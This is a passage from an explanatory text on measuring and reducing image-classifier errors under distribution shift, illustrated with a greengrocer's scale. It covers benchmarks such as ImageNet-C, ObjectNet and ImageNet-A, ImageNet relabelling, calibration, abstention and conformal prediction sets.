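E_worst = max(e₁, e₂, e₃, …)

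In the shop, the worst-group error is 45%, whatever the mix of groups. The overall error rate is an average of the group rates, so it can't be higher than the worst-group error for any mix of these groups. Worst-group error is therefore useful when nobody knows what customers will bring to the scale. It is also useful when a high error rate in one group would be unacceptable, however small that group is.

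This measure is unreliable when the groups are small. Suppose a test has ten groups of 20 photographs each, and the true error rate in every group is 10%. In about three out of four such tests, at least one group will have a measured error rate of 20% or more by chance. The shop should test the group that looks worst again on new photographs before doing anything about it.

Published results need the same caution. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tagged objects in ImageNet photographs with properties such as "rendition", which covers toys, drawings and other imitations. GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, correctly classified 77.9% of the photographs with a single correct label and 75.6% of the 410 renditions among them. The margin of error for 410 photographs is about 4 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. The accuracy of EfficientNetV2,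 a supervised classifier, fell from 88.8% overall to 79.0% on renditions, which is too large a drop to be due to chance.

### Damaging photographs on purpose

Developers can build a test of changed images without labelling new ones by damaging photographs that already have labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this with ImageNet's validation images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, JPEG compression and artificial snow, each at five levels of severity. Because each damaged image has an undamaged original, any difference in accuracy between the two sets must come from the damage.

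Some kinds of damage are much harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare a model's errors on each kind with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 kinds of damage, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. In 2019, ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning its error rates on damaged images averaged about three-quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7% of those images.

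On undamaged images, ResNet-50's error rate was 55% of AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so it had improved less on damaged images than on clean ones. To measure how much damage raises a model's error rate, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error rate on clean images from its error rate on damaged ones before the models are compared. Suppose the shop's old classifier mislabels 10% of sharp photographs and 30% of blurred ones, and a new classifier mislabels 4% and 24%. The ordinary ratio is 24/30, or 80%. The relative ratio is 20/20, or 100%, because blur raises both error rates by 20 points. The new classifier is still the better choice for blurred photographs. By this measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any progress between AlexNet and the ResNets.

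Small differences in mCE between papers may not be meaningful, because researchers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out this inconsistency and reports the plain average error rate alongside the mCE.

The mCE also gives each of the fifteen kinds of damage equal weight. Photographs taken at a greengrocer's scale won't have snow in them, but they will be blurred when a customer moves the bag too soon. The shop would learn more from the error rate for motion blur, weighted by how often its own photographs are blurred.

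Synthetic damage is of limited use for atypical produce, because software that can easily blur a photo of a tomato can't easily show the tomato's inside. The scores from 2019 are also a poor guide to newer models, many of which have learned from web images that include plenty of blur and noise. LAION-C uses stranger distortions for this reason.

### Photographing objects to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, the researchers randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An outline on the phone's screen showed how to position the object.

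In web photographs, a teapot usually stands upright in a kitchen or on a table, so a model can use the setting to guess the label. Choosing the setting at random removes most of this clue. Checks removed nearly half of the photographs, leaving 50,000 in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

Six networks released between 2012 and 2018 and trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% right on ObjectNet. Retraining its last layer on 64 ObjectNet photographs per class raised this to 50%. Seven people who named the objects in the ObjectNet photographs were right about 95% of the time.

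Some of the drop may be due more to framing than to unusual settings. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the networks had to classify whole scenes, often with several objects in view, when they should have been given only the part containing the labelled object. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), isolating the object improves performance by 20 to 30%. If those are percentage points, framing explains roughly half of the original drop or more. A shop can avoid this problem by cropping each photograph to the pan of the scale.

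Barbu and colleagues also tried to measure the separate effects of room, rotation and camera angle. For ResNet-152, the gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which exaggerates the gaps. With about 40 photographs per class in each room, the gap between the best and worst of four rooms would be ten points or more even if the room made no difference. The overall drop isn't exaggerated in this way because it is calculated from all the photographs together.

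ObjectNet includes tomatoes, lemons and bananas, but it doesn't test cut produce because the researchers could not ask people to damage their belongings. They also did not control colour. A greengrocer could extend the method by having staff pick a product, a state and a variety at random, prepare the item and photograph it with the camera above the scale. This would give an error rate for each group, and the greengrocer could average these rates, weighting each group by how common it is in the shop.

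### Collecting a model's mistakes

A test set can also consist of photographs that a model has already misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. They also limited how often the same mistake could appear, then chose clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 ended up in the test set. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in total.

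A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of the ImageNet-A images right. Such networks usually get at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Graduate students who tested themselves on ImageNet-A also got about 90%.

The researchers removed the photographs that were easy for ResNet-50, so the 2.17% doesn't estimate how often it recognises dragonflies or other objects in general. The filter also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two equally accurate classifiers each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, with 40 errors in common. On a test made from the first classifier's 100 errors, the first scores 0% and the second scores 60%. A test made from the second classifier's errors would reverse the scores.

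ImageNet-A is also hard for networks other than ResNet-50. AlexNet, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 also scored about 2%. The best result in the paper was 28.2%, from DeiT-base, a transformer with a very different design from ResNet-50. Some of its lead may reflect a real improvement, and some may come from making different mistakes from the networks used in the filter. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still got less than 2% of the rest right.

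Newer models do much better on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and the image-text model SigLIP 2 on both collections to look for wrong labels. Their counts imply that the two models agreed on the official label for about 58% of 18,574 ObjectNet photographs and 40% of ImageNet-A, so each model's accuracy must be at least that high. The testing conditions differed from those of 2019, so the comparison with the old figures is rough, but results such as 29% and 2% clearly no longer describe what good models can do.

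A collection of mistakes is still useful for finding out what goes wrong. If the shop kept every photograph that its classifier misread, staff might notice that half of them showed sliced produce. They could not calculate an error rate from those photographs, because the collection would leave out the ones the classifier got right.

### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on ordinary images usually do better on changed images too. Effective robustness measures whether a model does better on the changed images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Researchers plot the two accuracies of many existing models against each other and fit a curve, β. The effective robustness of a model is then

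R = a_changed − β(a_ordinary)

where a_ordinary and a_changed are its accuracies on the two test sets. Suppose that, judging by earlier classifiers, one that gets 97% of ordinary produce right should get 64% of cut produce right. A new classifier with 97% and 72% has an effective robustness of 8 points. Whatever its developers did, it helped with cut produce in particular.

By this measure, the CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested on sketches had an effective robustness of about 36 points. It still had about 31 points after they removed the closest web images from its training data.

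A less accurate classifier can have higher effective robustness. For example, a classifier might get 90% of ordinary produce right and 55% of cut produce, where the curve predicts 40%. Its effective robustness would be 15 points, but it would still be less accurate on both kinds of produce than the classifier with 97% and 72%. Effective robustness can help researchers find training methods that work, but a shop choosing a classifier should compare error rates.

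The result also depends on which images count as ordinary. ImageNet's validation photographs are more like the photographs an ImageNet classifier is trained on than the web images CLIP is trained on. If CLIP scores lower on them for this reason, the curve predicts a lower score for it on changed images, which makes its measured effective robustness higher.

### Can the shop estimate errors without labels?

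Labelling hundreds of photographs takes time, but the error rate generally can't be estimated from the classifier's answers alone. Suppose the shop sells trays of white potato cubes one week and identical-looking turnip cubes the next, and the classifier answers "potato" throughout. The error rate on these trays goes from 0% to 100%, even though the photographs look the same and the classifier gives the same answers with the same confidence. Any estimate made without labels therefore depends on an assumption about how images and labels are related, which the shop can't check without labelling some images.

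The simplest method is to average the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is calibrated and its average confidence is 92%, about 8% of its answers are wrong. The method fails when calibration is worse in use than in testing. Suppose the shop's classifier has an average confidence of 96% on ordinary produce, 85% on cut produce and 80% on unusual colours. For the shop's current mix, the method gives an estimated error rate of 7.8%, about half the true rate of 15.3%.

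Developers can refine this method by choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test images below it equals the error rate on those images. They then estimate the error rate on new images as the share that falls below the same threshold. This corrects for a classifier that is equally overconfident on all images, but not for one that is overconfident mainly on cut produce.

Another approach compares two classifiers. When they give different labels to the same photograph, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of photographs, their average error rate is at least 10%. To turn this minimum into an estimate, the shop has to assume how often both classifiers make the same mistake. Two classifiers trained only on red tomatoes may well both label a yellow one as a lemon.

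A single classifier can also give different labels to nearly identical images. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion test set, ImageNet-P, with sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes very slightly, for example by tilting or getting brighter. They measured how often the label changed, which they call the flip probability. The shop could do the same with a short video of each weighing. If the label changes from "melon" to "squash" while the item stays on the scale, at least one of those labels is wrong. This check would miss items that get the same wrong label throughout the video.

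#### Adjusting the mix

Developers can also keep the labelled test set and estimate only how the mix has changed. Take the shop in October, when it sells more squash. Suppose tests have shown that the classifier recognises 90% of squash and also answers "squash" for 0.5% of everything else. If it now answers "squash" at 23% of weighings, the true share s satisfies

0.9s + 0.005(1 − s) = 0.23

which gives about 25%. The shop can put this share into the formula for the overall error rate. The calculation assumes that squash still look like the squash in the test set. If a new variety arrives that the classifier recognises only half the time, the estimated share will be too low, and so will the estimated error rate.

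When the appearance of the produce changes instead, developers can give more weight to test photographs of the kinds that have become more common. This works only if the correct label for a given image has not changed and the test set contains some photographs of every kind. If the test set has no photographs of sliced tomatoes, for example, developers cannot use weighting to find out how well the classifier handles them.

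These methods are best used as warnings. If the average confidence drops or two classifiers start to disagree more often, the shop should label a few hundred recent photographs chosen at random. If the classifier learns from corrections, the shop should also keep these photographs out of its training, because a classifier can't be fairly tested on photographs it was trained on.

### When the label is wrong

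Test labels contain mistakes too, and when a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. Suppose the classifier mislabels 4% of the shop's test photographs and, independently, 3% of the test labels are wrong. If the classifier's mistakes never match the wrong labels, the measured error rate is 0.97 × 4% + 3%, or about 6.9%.

Wrong labels can also make the measured error rate too low. If the supplier's staff mistook pale beetroot for turnip in both the training and the test photographs, the classifier would learn the mistake, and repeating it would count as correct. Both effects occur in ImageNet, where they have distorted comparisons between kinds of models.

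In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues published new labels for 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes. They left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to tell apart. Trained annotators listed every object in an image that belonged to an ImageNet class. They found more than one valid label in 37.9% of the images and none in 4.3%. In 9.5% of the images, including some with several valid labels, the original label was wrong but at least one other label was valid.

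The table shows each model's accuracy with the original and the new labels, using the answer format that worked best for it.

| Model | Kind | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 68.74% | 76.68% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 76.40% | 82.36% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Image-text model | 84.14% | 87.12% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised classifier | 88.17% | 88.91% |
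| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 90.13% | 90.04% |

GPT-4o's gap to EVA-02 shrinks from 13.7 to 7.7 points, so almost half of it came from the labels and the scoring rules. The new rules are more generous, because an answer is correct if it matches any of an image's labels. Kisel and colleagues also counted every answer as correct for images without a valid label. Leaving those images out would lower GPT-4o's new score to 81.6% and EVA-02's to 89.6%, which widens the gap only slightly, to 8 points.

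EVA-02's score was nearly the same under both sets of labels, but many of the answers counted as correct were different. 84.4% of its answers were correct under both sets, 5.8% only under the original labels, and 5.7% only under the new ones. On images where the annotators replaced the original label with a single different one, EVA-02 scored 26.8% and GPT-4o scored 38.3%. EVA-02 probably scored lower because it learned from ImageNet's training labels and picked up some of the same mistakes. On images where the annotators confirmed a single original label, EVA-02 scored 96.4% and GPT-4o scored 86.1%.

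#### The answer format

The way researchers ask for an answer can change a multimodal language model's score more than the new labels do. On a sample of 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose among four names and the three wrong ones were random. It scored 90.7% when the three wrong names were ones that another model often confused with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 class names.

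Other details affected some models but not others. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6% with one image per request to 27.2% with ten, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Qwen3-VL scored 64.2% when it answered with class names and 48.0% when it answered with numbers from a list. Putting only images from the same class in a request inflated GPT-4o's accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0%, because it tended to give them all the same label.

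A shop that rents such a model should therefore test it with the exact request the till will send, including the full list of 40 products. It should also shuffle the test photographs, because 20 tomatoes in a row could make the model seem more accurate than it will be with real customers.

#### Relabelling the new labels

The new labels also contained mistakes. Kisel and colleagues rechecked the 2,972 images whose new labels did not include the original one. For each image, the annotators saw the original label, the new label and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without knowing which was which. GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the new label for about half of these images. Where it had, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own for 52.6% of the images with one new label and 49.5% of those with several.

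Among the disputed images with one new label, 50.6% of the first-round labels were completely wrong. These images were among the hardest, so the rate for the whole set must be much lower. However, the second round left out images where the new label confirmed the original, and some of those labels may still be wrong. Annotators may also be more inclined to accept a model's answer if they see it, even without knowing its source, which would inflate that model's score.

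In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, extended the work to all 50,000 validation images. They started from scratch, with seven trained annotators who also drew a box around each object. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contained no object from any ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

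The August scores followed the same pattern as those in March. Leaving out the images with no valid label raised GPT-5.4's score from 72.5% to 77.6% and EVA-02's from 91.3% to 91.4%. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-4o did in March, but this doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because the August test included the wild animals and used different scoring rules.

Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can label a collection of this size properly in one pass, because many problems appear only during the work. At first, their annotators marked every object they could find, even some only a few dozen pixels across. The labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the team changed the rule to objects that stand out when a person first sees the image. They also revised class names and definitions along the way, and in August they were still checking earlier images against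 the final rules. Earlier relabelling projects had found several valid labels in only 11% to 22% of images. Some of the difference between projects comes from their instructions about what to mark, so a model's measured error rate depends partly on those instructions.

Accepting any valid label also makes the task easier than the shop's, since a model can succeed by naming whichever object it recognises best. To test this, Volkov and colleagues cropped the images so that each crop contained only one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on the crops, and SigLIP 2's fell from 89.0% to 78.9%. Some objects were small or peripheral, which made the crops harder, but the crop scores are more relevant to a scale that holds one product at a time.

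#### Wrong labels in harder tests

Label errors can be more common in test sets designed to be difficult. When GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed on an answer for an ImageNet image from one of ImageNet-A's classes, the answer contradicted the new ImageNet label 2.6% of the time. When they agreed on an ImageNet-A image, the answer contradicted the official label 14.8% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong labels and conclude that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs are mislabeled. The same method gives at least 436 mislabeled photographs out of 18,574 for ObjectNet.

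ImageNet-A probably contains some wrong labels, because its filter keeps only photographs where the model's answer differs from the label. A photograph of a damselfly labelled "dragonfly" is likely to pass that filter, and a person checking by eye may miss the error. But the estimate assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs because models misclassify them, so shared mistakes are probably more common there, and the true number of wrong labels could be below 433.

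The shop's staff can handle the produce, unlike people who label photographs from the web. If the staff record what each item is when they photograph it, even a tray of white cubes will be labeled correctly.

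## Can a classifier tell when to ask a person?

A shop can lower its error rate without changing its classifier by accepting only the more confident answers and asking a person about the rest. Researchers call this abstention. In the simplest version, the shop chooses a confidence threshold, such as 80%. The till charges the price automatically when the classifier's confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise the customer or a member of staff identifies the item. A higher threshold reduces coverage, which is the share of photographs that get an automatic answer, but it usually reduces the error rate among those answers too.

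Asking a person when confidence is low only works if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. This is generally true for ordinary produce. A classifier is more often confident and wrong on produce that is cut or unusually coloured, so a confidence threshold lets through many of the errors the shop most wants to catch.

### Three per cent overall, 30% for cut produce

Suppose the shop tries a threshold on 1,000 weighings, of which 880 are ordinary produce and 120 are cut.

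| | Weighings | Errors without a threshold | Answered automatically | Errors among these | Error rate among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 880 | 35 | 740 | 6 | 0.8% |
| Cut | 120 | 48 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Overall | 1,000 | 83 | 800 | 24 | 3% |

Coverage is 80%, and the overall error rate falls from 8.3% to 3%. The error rate for ordinary produce falls to a fifth of what it was, but the rate for cut produce only falls from 40% to 30%. Three-quarters of the remaining errors are on cut produce, which makes up 7.5% of the automatic answers. The till sends 200 items to a person, and the classifier was right about 141 of them.

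Raising the threshold might not help. Suppose 30 of the 60 accepted cut items have a confidence above 95%, and the classifier mislabels 12 of those 30. A threshold of 95% would then raise the error rate for accepted cut produce from 30% to 40%, because the classifier tends to be more confident in its mistakes on cut produce than in its correct answers.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found such effects in real data. They tested five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts, each with a shortcut that fails for some groups. In one collection, the background usually indicates whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, so networks do badly on birds in front of the wrong background. Average accuracy rose with the threshold in all five collections, but accuracy in the worst group went up and down in three of them,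 including the birds. In a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. In a collection of sentence pairs, it improved steadily. When the model answered only the half it was more confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group, compared with a rise from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group.

Jones and colleagues also tried networks trained to reach similar accuracy in every group. Abstaining improved these networks' accuracy in every group, but the training required a group label for each training image. A shop would have to mark which of its photographs show cut produce, which is not much work for a few thousand of them.

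The networks in these tests are old, and most of the tasks had only two possible answers. A newer model may make fewer confident mistakes. To find out, the shop has to count the accepted errors on cut produce separately, because the overall 3% doesn't reveal them.

### Trusting confidence less on unusual photographs

If a classifier is overconfident on unusual photographs, developers can measure how unusual each photograph is and adjust its confidence to match. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the atypicality of an image x and of a class k as

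a(x) = −maxₖ ln p(x|k)

a(k) = −ln p(k)

The atypicality of a class depends only on how common the class is. If 500 of the shop's 20,000 training photographs show tomatoes and 12 show quinces, the atypicality is about 3.7 for tomatoes and 7.4 for quinces.

The atypicality of an image is harder to compute, because an ordinary classifier doesn't estimate p(x|k), the probability of an image given its class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore find the centre of each class's feature vectors in the training images. They assume that the vectors of every class have the same bell-shaped distribution around their centre. The atypicality of a new image then depends only on its distance from the nearest centre, relative to the spread of that distribution.

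They sorted test images by atypicality into five equal groups and calculated each group's calibration error. They divided each group's images into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more images. If a classifier were 85% confident about every image in a group and classified 77% of them correctly, the group's calibration error would be 0.08. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, before and after two kinds of adjustment.

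| Group of images | No adjustment | Same adjustment for all images | Adjustment by atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical fifth | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Second fifth | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Third fifth | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Most atypical fifth | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

Without adjustment, calibration error was nearly four times as high on the most atypical images as on the most typical ones. When the researchers compared answers with similar confidence, such as about 80%, those on atypical images were still right less often, so a threshold on confidence alone can't account for the difference.

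The usual adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the scores of every image by the same number. Yuksekgonul and colleagues replace each class's score with

φ(a(x)) · ln p(k|x) + Sₖ

where p(k|x) is the classifier's original probability for class k, φ is a factor that depends on the image's atypicality, and Sₖ is a correction for the class. The factor has three adjustable numbers and each class has one, so the shop would need to fit 43 numbers on labelled photographs. Suppose two photographs both have scores of 4, 2 and 1, which give "tomato" a confidence of 84%. If the factor is 1 for the typical photograph and 0.5 for the atypical one, and the class corrections are zero, the atypical one's confidence falls to 63%. With a threshold of 80%, the till would accept the first answer and ask a person about the second.

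The method's gains over temperature scaling vary a lot. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it reduced the calibration error of the most atypical fifth of images from 0.073 to 0.041. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error was 0.109, slightly worse than temperature scaling's 0.105. The gains also depend on how atypicality is measured. For a larger network, ResNet-152, the method reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.026 when atypicality was the distance from a class centre, but it brought no gain when atypicality was the average distance to the five nearest training images.

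The method also improved accuracy in a test on photographs of skin conditions. Accuracy was at least 69% for every skin-tone group, compared with at most 63% under temperature scaling, even when each skin tone had its own temperature. The class corrections must have caused the improvement, because dividing all the scores by one temperature never changes which score is highest.

These vision networks are about ten years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The ImageNet test was also easier than the shop's problem, because its "atypical" images were the strangest fifth of an ordinary collection and similar images were available for fitting the adjustment. If the shop fits its 43 numbers on photographs of whole produce, the factor may be wrong for diced turnip.

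### Asking a multimodal language model how sure it is

A request to a multimodal language model can ask for a confidence score along with the answer, but the score is often too high. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) reports that these models frequently give wrong answers with high certainty. It argues that a single score mixes two kinds of failure, since a model may misread the image or may read it correctly and then reason badly. It also reports that what a model has learned from language often outweighs its uncertainty about the image, much as associating yellow with lemons might make it too sure that a yellow fruit is a lemon.

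One remedy is to train the model to output its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence separately. No labels exist for whether a model has perceived an image correctly, so the training uses two substitutes: how much the model's output changes when the image is altered, and how evenly its probabilities are spread over possible next words. This training improved calibration on thirteen benchmarks and also made the answers more accurate.

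Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a threshold more useful. A model that is right 85% of the time and states 85% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measures how closely the stated confidence of two Qwen3-VL models, with four and eight billion parameters, depends on the steps that led to the answer. The training by Xiao and colleagues lowered the calibration error but did not strengthen this dependence, which was weakest for the visual steps. Stated confidence can therefore become more accurate on average without reflecting whether the model misread a particular photograph.

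A shop that rents such a model usually can't retrain it, but it can test the model's confidence figures. It could send a few hundred photographs with known labels, group the answers by confidence and count the errors in each group, treating cut produce and unusual colours separately. If the model gives almost every answer the same confidence, such as 95%, the shop needs another signal. It could send each photograph several times and ask a person when the answers differ, though this would miss errors that the model repeats.

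### Why unfamiliar images are not always errors

Another approach is to ask a person whenever a photograph looks unfamiliar, regardless of the classifier's confidence. The atypicality score can detect these photographs if the shop sets a limit for it. This approach suits products missing from the list, such as the pomelo, because asking a person about them is always worthwhile.

For products on the list, an unfamiliar appearance doesn't mean the classifier's answer is wrong. A sliced tomato may lie far from every class centre but still be closest to "tomato", so the detector flags it and the customer has to confirm a label that was already correct. The detector can also miss errors. A yellow tomato may lie close to the centre of "lemon", which makes its atypicality low, so the detector doesn't flag it and the till charges for a lemon.

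Suppose the shop weighs 50 sliced tomatoes and 50 yellow ones.

| | Wrong labels | Flagged by the detector | Wrong labels among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced tomatoes | 20 | 45 | 19 |
| Yellow tomatoes | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Both | 42 | 50 | 21 |

The detector misses half of the errors, and nearly all of the missed errors are on yellow tomatoes. Of its 50 flags, 29 are unnecessary. A stricter limit would flag more yellow tomatoes but also more ordinary lemons.

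Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend using atypicality together with confidence instead of sorting images into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Low confidence on a typical image often means that two labels both fit, which a person holding the item can quickly settle. High confidence is less trustworthy when the image is atypical. A shop could therefore require 80% confidence for typical photographs and 95% for atypical ones. This would spare the customer some needless questions about sliced tomatoes, but a yellow tomato that looks like a typical lemon and is labeled as one with 97% confidence would still pass both tests.

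### Short lists from conformal prediction

Instead of choosing between an automatic answer and an open question, the till can show a few likely products and let the customer pick one. The simplest version always shows the three most probable labels, but that is more than necessary for an ordinary tomato and may be too few for diced vegetables. Conformal prediction produces lists whose length depends on the photograph, and it lets the shop decide how often the list should contain the right product. For lists that contain it at least 90% of the time, the basic method works like this:

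1. Collect labelled photographs that the classifier did not learn from, say 499. These are the calibration photographs.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A tomato that got 84% for "tomato" scores 0.16, and a yellow tomato that got 5% scores 0.95.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number (499 + 1) × 0.9 = 450. Suppose it is 0.85.
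4. For a new photograph, list every label that would score 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

If the classifier gives an ordinary tomato 84% for "tomato", 11% for "red pepper" and 4% for "apple", its list of possible labels contains only "tomato". If it gives a squat pepper 50% for "red pepper" and 46% for "tomato", the list contains both.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration photographs, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 450, which puts the correct label on the list. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one will produce long lists. Researchers call the share of lists that contain the correct label "coverage",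 which is different from the share of photographs that get an automatic answer.

The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that the calibration photographs and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. Last year's photographs of whole produce and today's photograph of a tray of diced turnip don't meet this condition.

#### Why the guarantee fails for cut produce

Suppose 97% of the calibration photographs show whole produce and 3% show cut produce. The lists contain the right product for 92% of whole items but only 40% of cut ones. The average is 90.4%, so the guarantee holds even though most lists for cut produce omit the right product. If cut produce rises to 20% of weighings, the average falls to 81.6%.

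*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) points out that an average guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups and may not hold after a distribution shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a method can reach 90% by covering all the familiar examples and failing on the unfamiliar ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the lists met their target on ordinary test images but missed it when the source of the images changed, and also when only the mix of classes changed, as it would if the shop sold more squash in October.

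Longer lists for difficult photographs don't necessarily solve the problem. If the classifier gives a slice of tomato 97% for "grapefruit", the list contains only that wrong label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested two versions of conformal prediction on ImageNet, with the target that 95% of lists include the correct label. Both versions fell short of the target on atypical images and on images where the classifier had low confidence.

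Grouping images by atypicality and confidence, and setting a separate threshold for each group, improved the results. The average list shrank from 21.3 to 15.6 names out of 1,000 with one version of the method and grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with the other. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) explains that if the groups don't overlap, calibrating each one separately makes the guarantee hold within each group. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration photographs per group. With only nine, the threshold is the highest of their scores, so the lists are likely to be very long.

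The till also has to assign each new item to a group. It can calculate atypicality and confidence from the photograph, but it can't determine with certainty whether the item is cut. A "cut or peeled" button on the screen would solve this without any further modelling.

The shop needs labelled photographs of what it sells now, whatever method it uses. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if images and labels can change in any way, no method can find the right threshold for every class without labels from the new setting. The identical-looking trays of potato and turnip cubes are an example.

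### Do short lists make people more accurate?

A list that contains the right product helps only if the person picks that product. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). In the image task, people saw ObjectNet photographs for 0.22 seconds each and chose among 20 classes. One group had no help, one saw CLIP's three highest-ranked labels, and one saw conformal lists based on the same model. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about 95% of the time, but the conformal lists averaged 1.68 labels instead of three.

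People given conformal lists were the most accurate in all three tasks. In the image task, they outscored people given three names by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, and people given no help by 0.8 standard deviations. The advantage of three names over no help was too small to rule out chance. Conformal lists helped most when they contained a single name. They didn't consistently make people faster, perhaps because reading a list takes time.

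Asking a person isn't always more accurate than using the model alone. In a task about the emotions in online comments, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, while people with conformal lists were right 59.1% of the time and those with three names 55.4%. In the image task, people were more accurate than the model even without help, but the conformal lists tended to make them less accurate on objects that CLIP often got wrong, such as batteries and buckets. The lists would probably have the same effect on cut produce in the shop.

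Cresswell and colleagues calibrated their lists on the same kind of photographs that people later saw. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) also tested altered images. They asked 600 people to label 16 ImageNet photographs each, 12 of which had severe blur, snow or frost added. People could search all 1,000 labels, and saw either no suggestions, the model's first choice, its first ten choices or a conformal list. The first choice and the first ten choices were shown with the model's confidence.

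On damaged images that were easy for the model, people did best with a single suggestion (89.6%) and worst with a conformal list (79.5%). The table shows the results for damaged images that were hard for the model, grouped by the length of the conformal list.

| What people saw | Right label shown (lists of about 30) | People's accuracy | Right label shown (lists of about 91) | People's accuracy |
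|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| First choice | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| First ten choices | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal list | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

When the model's first choice was always wrong, people who saw it scored about seven points lower than people who saw no suggestion. Conformal lists nearly doubled accuracy on one set of hard images and made no difference on the other. Each set contained only ten images, so the results could differ considerably with another ten.

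The conformal lists performed as well as they did because they still contained the right label for 90% of these hard images. The damage made the model less confident, so the lists grew longer. If slicing a tomato instead makes a classifier confidently wrong, the list stays short and omits "tomato". The results therefore probably apply better to blurred photographs than to cut produce.

#### Must the customer choose from the list?

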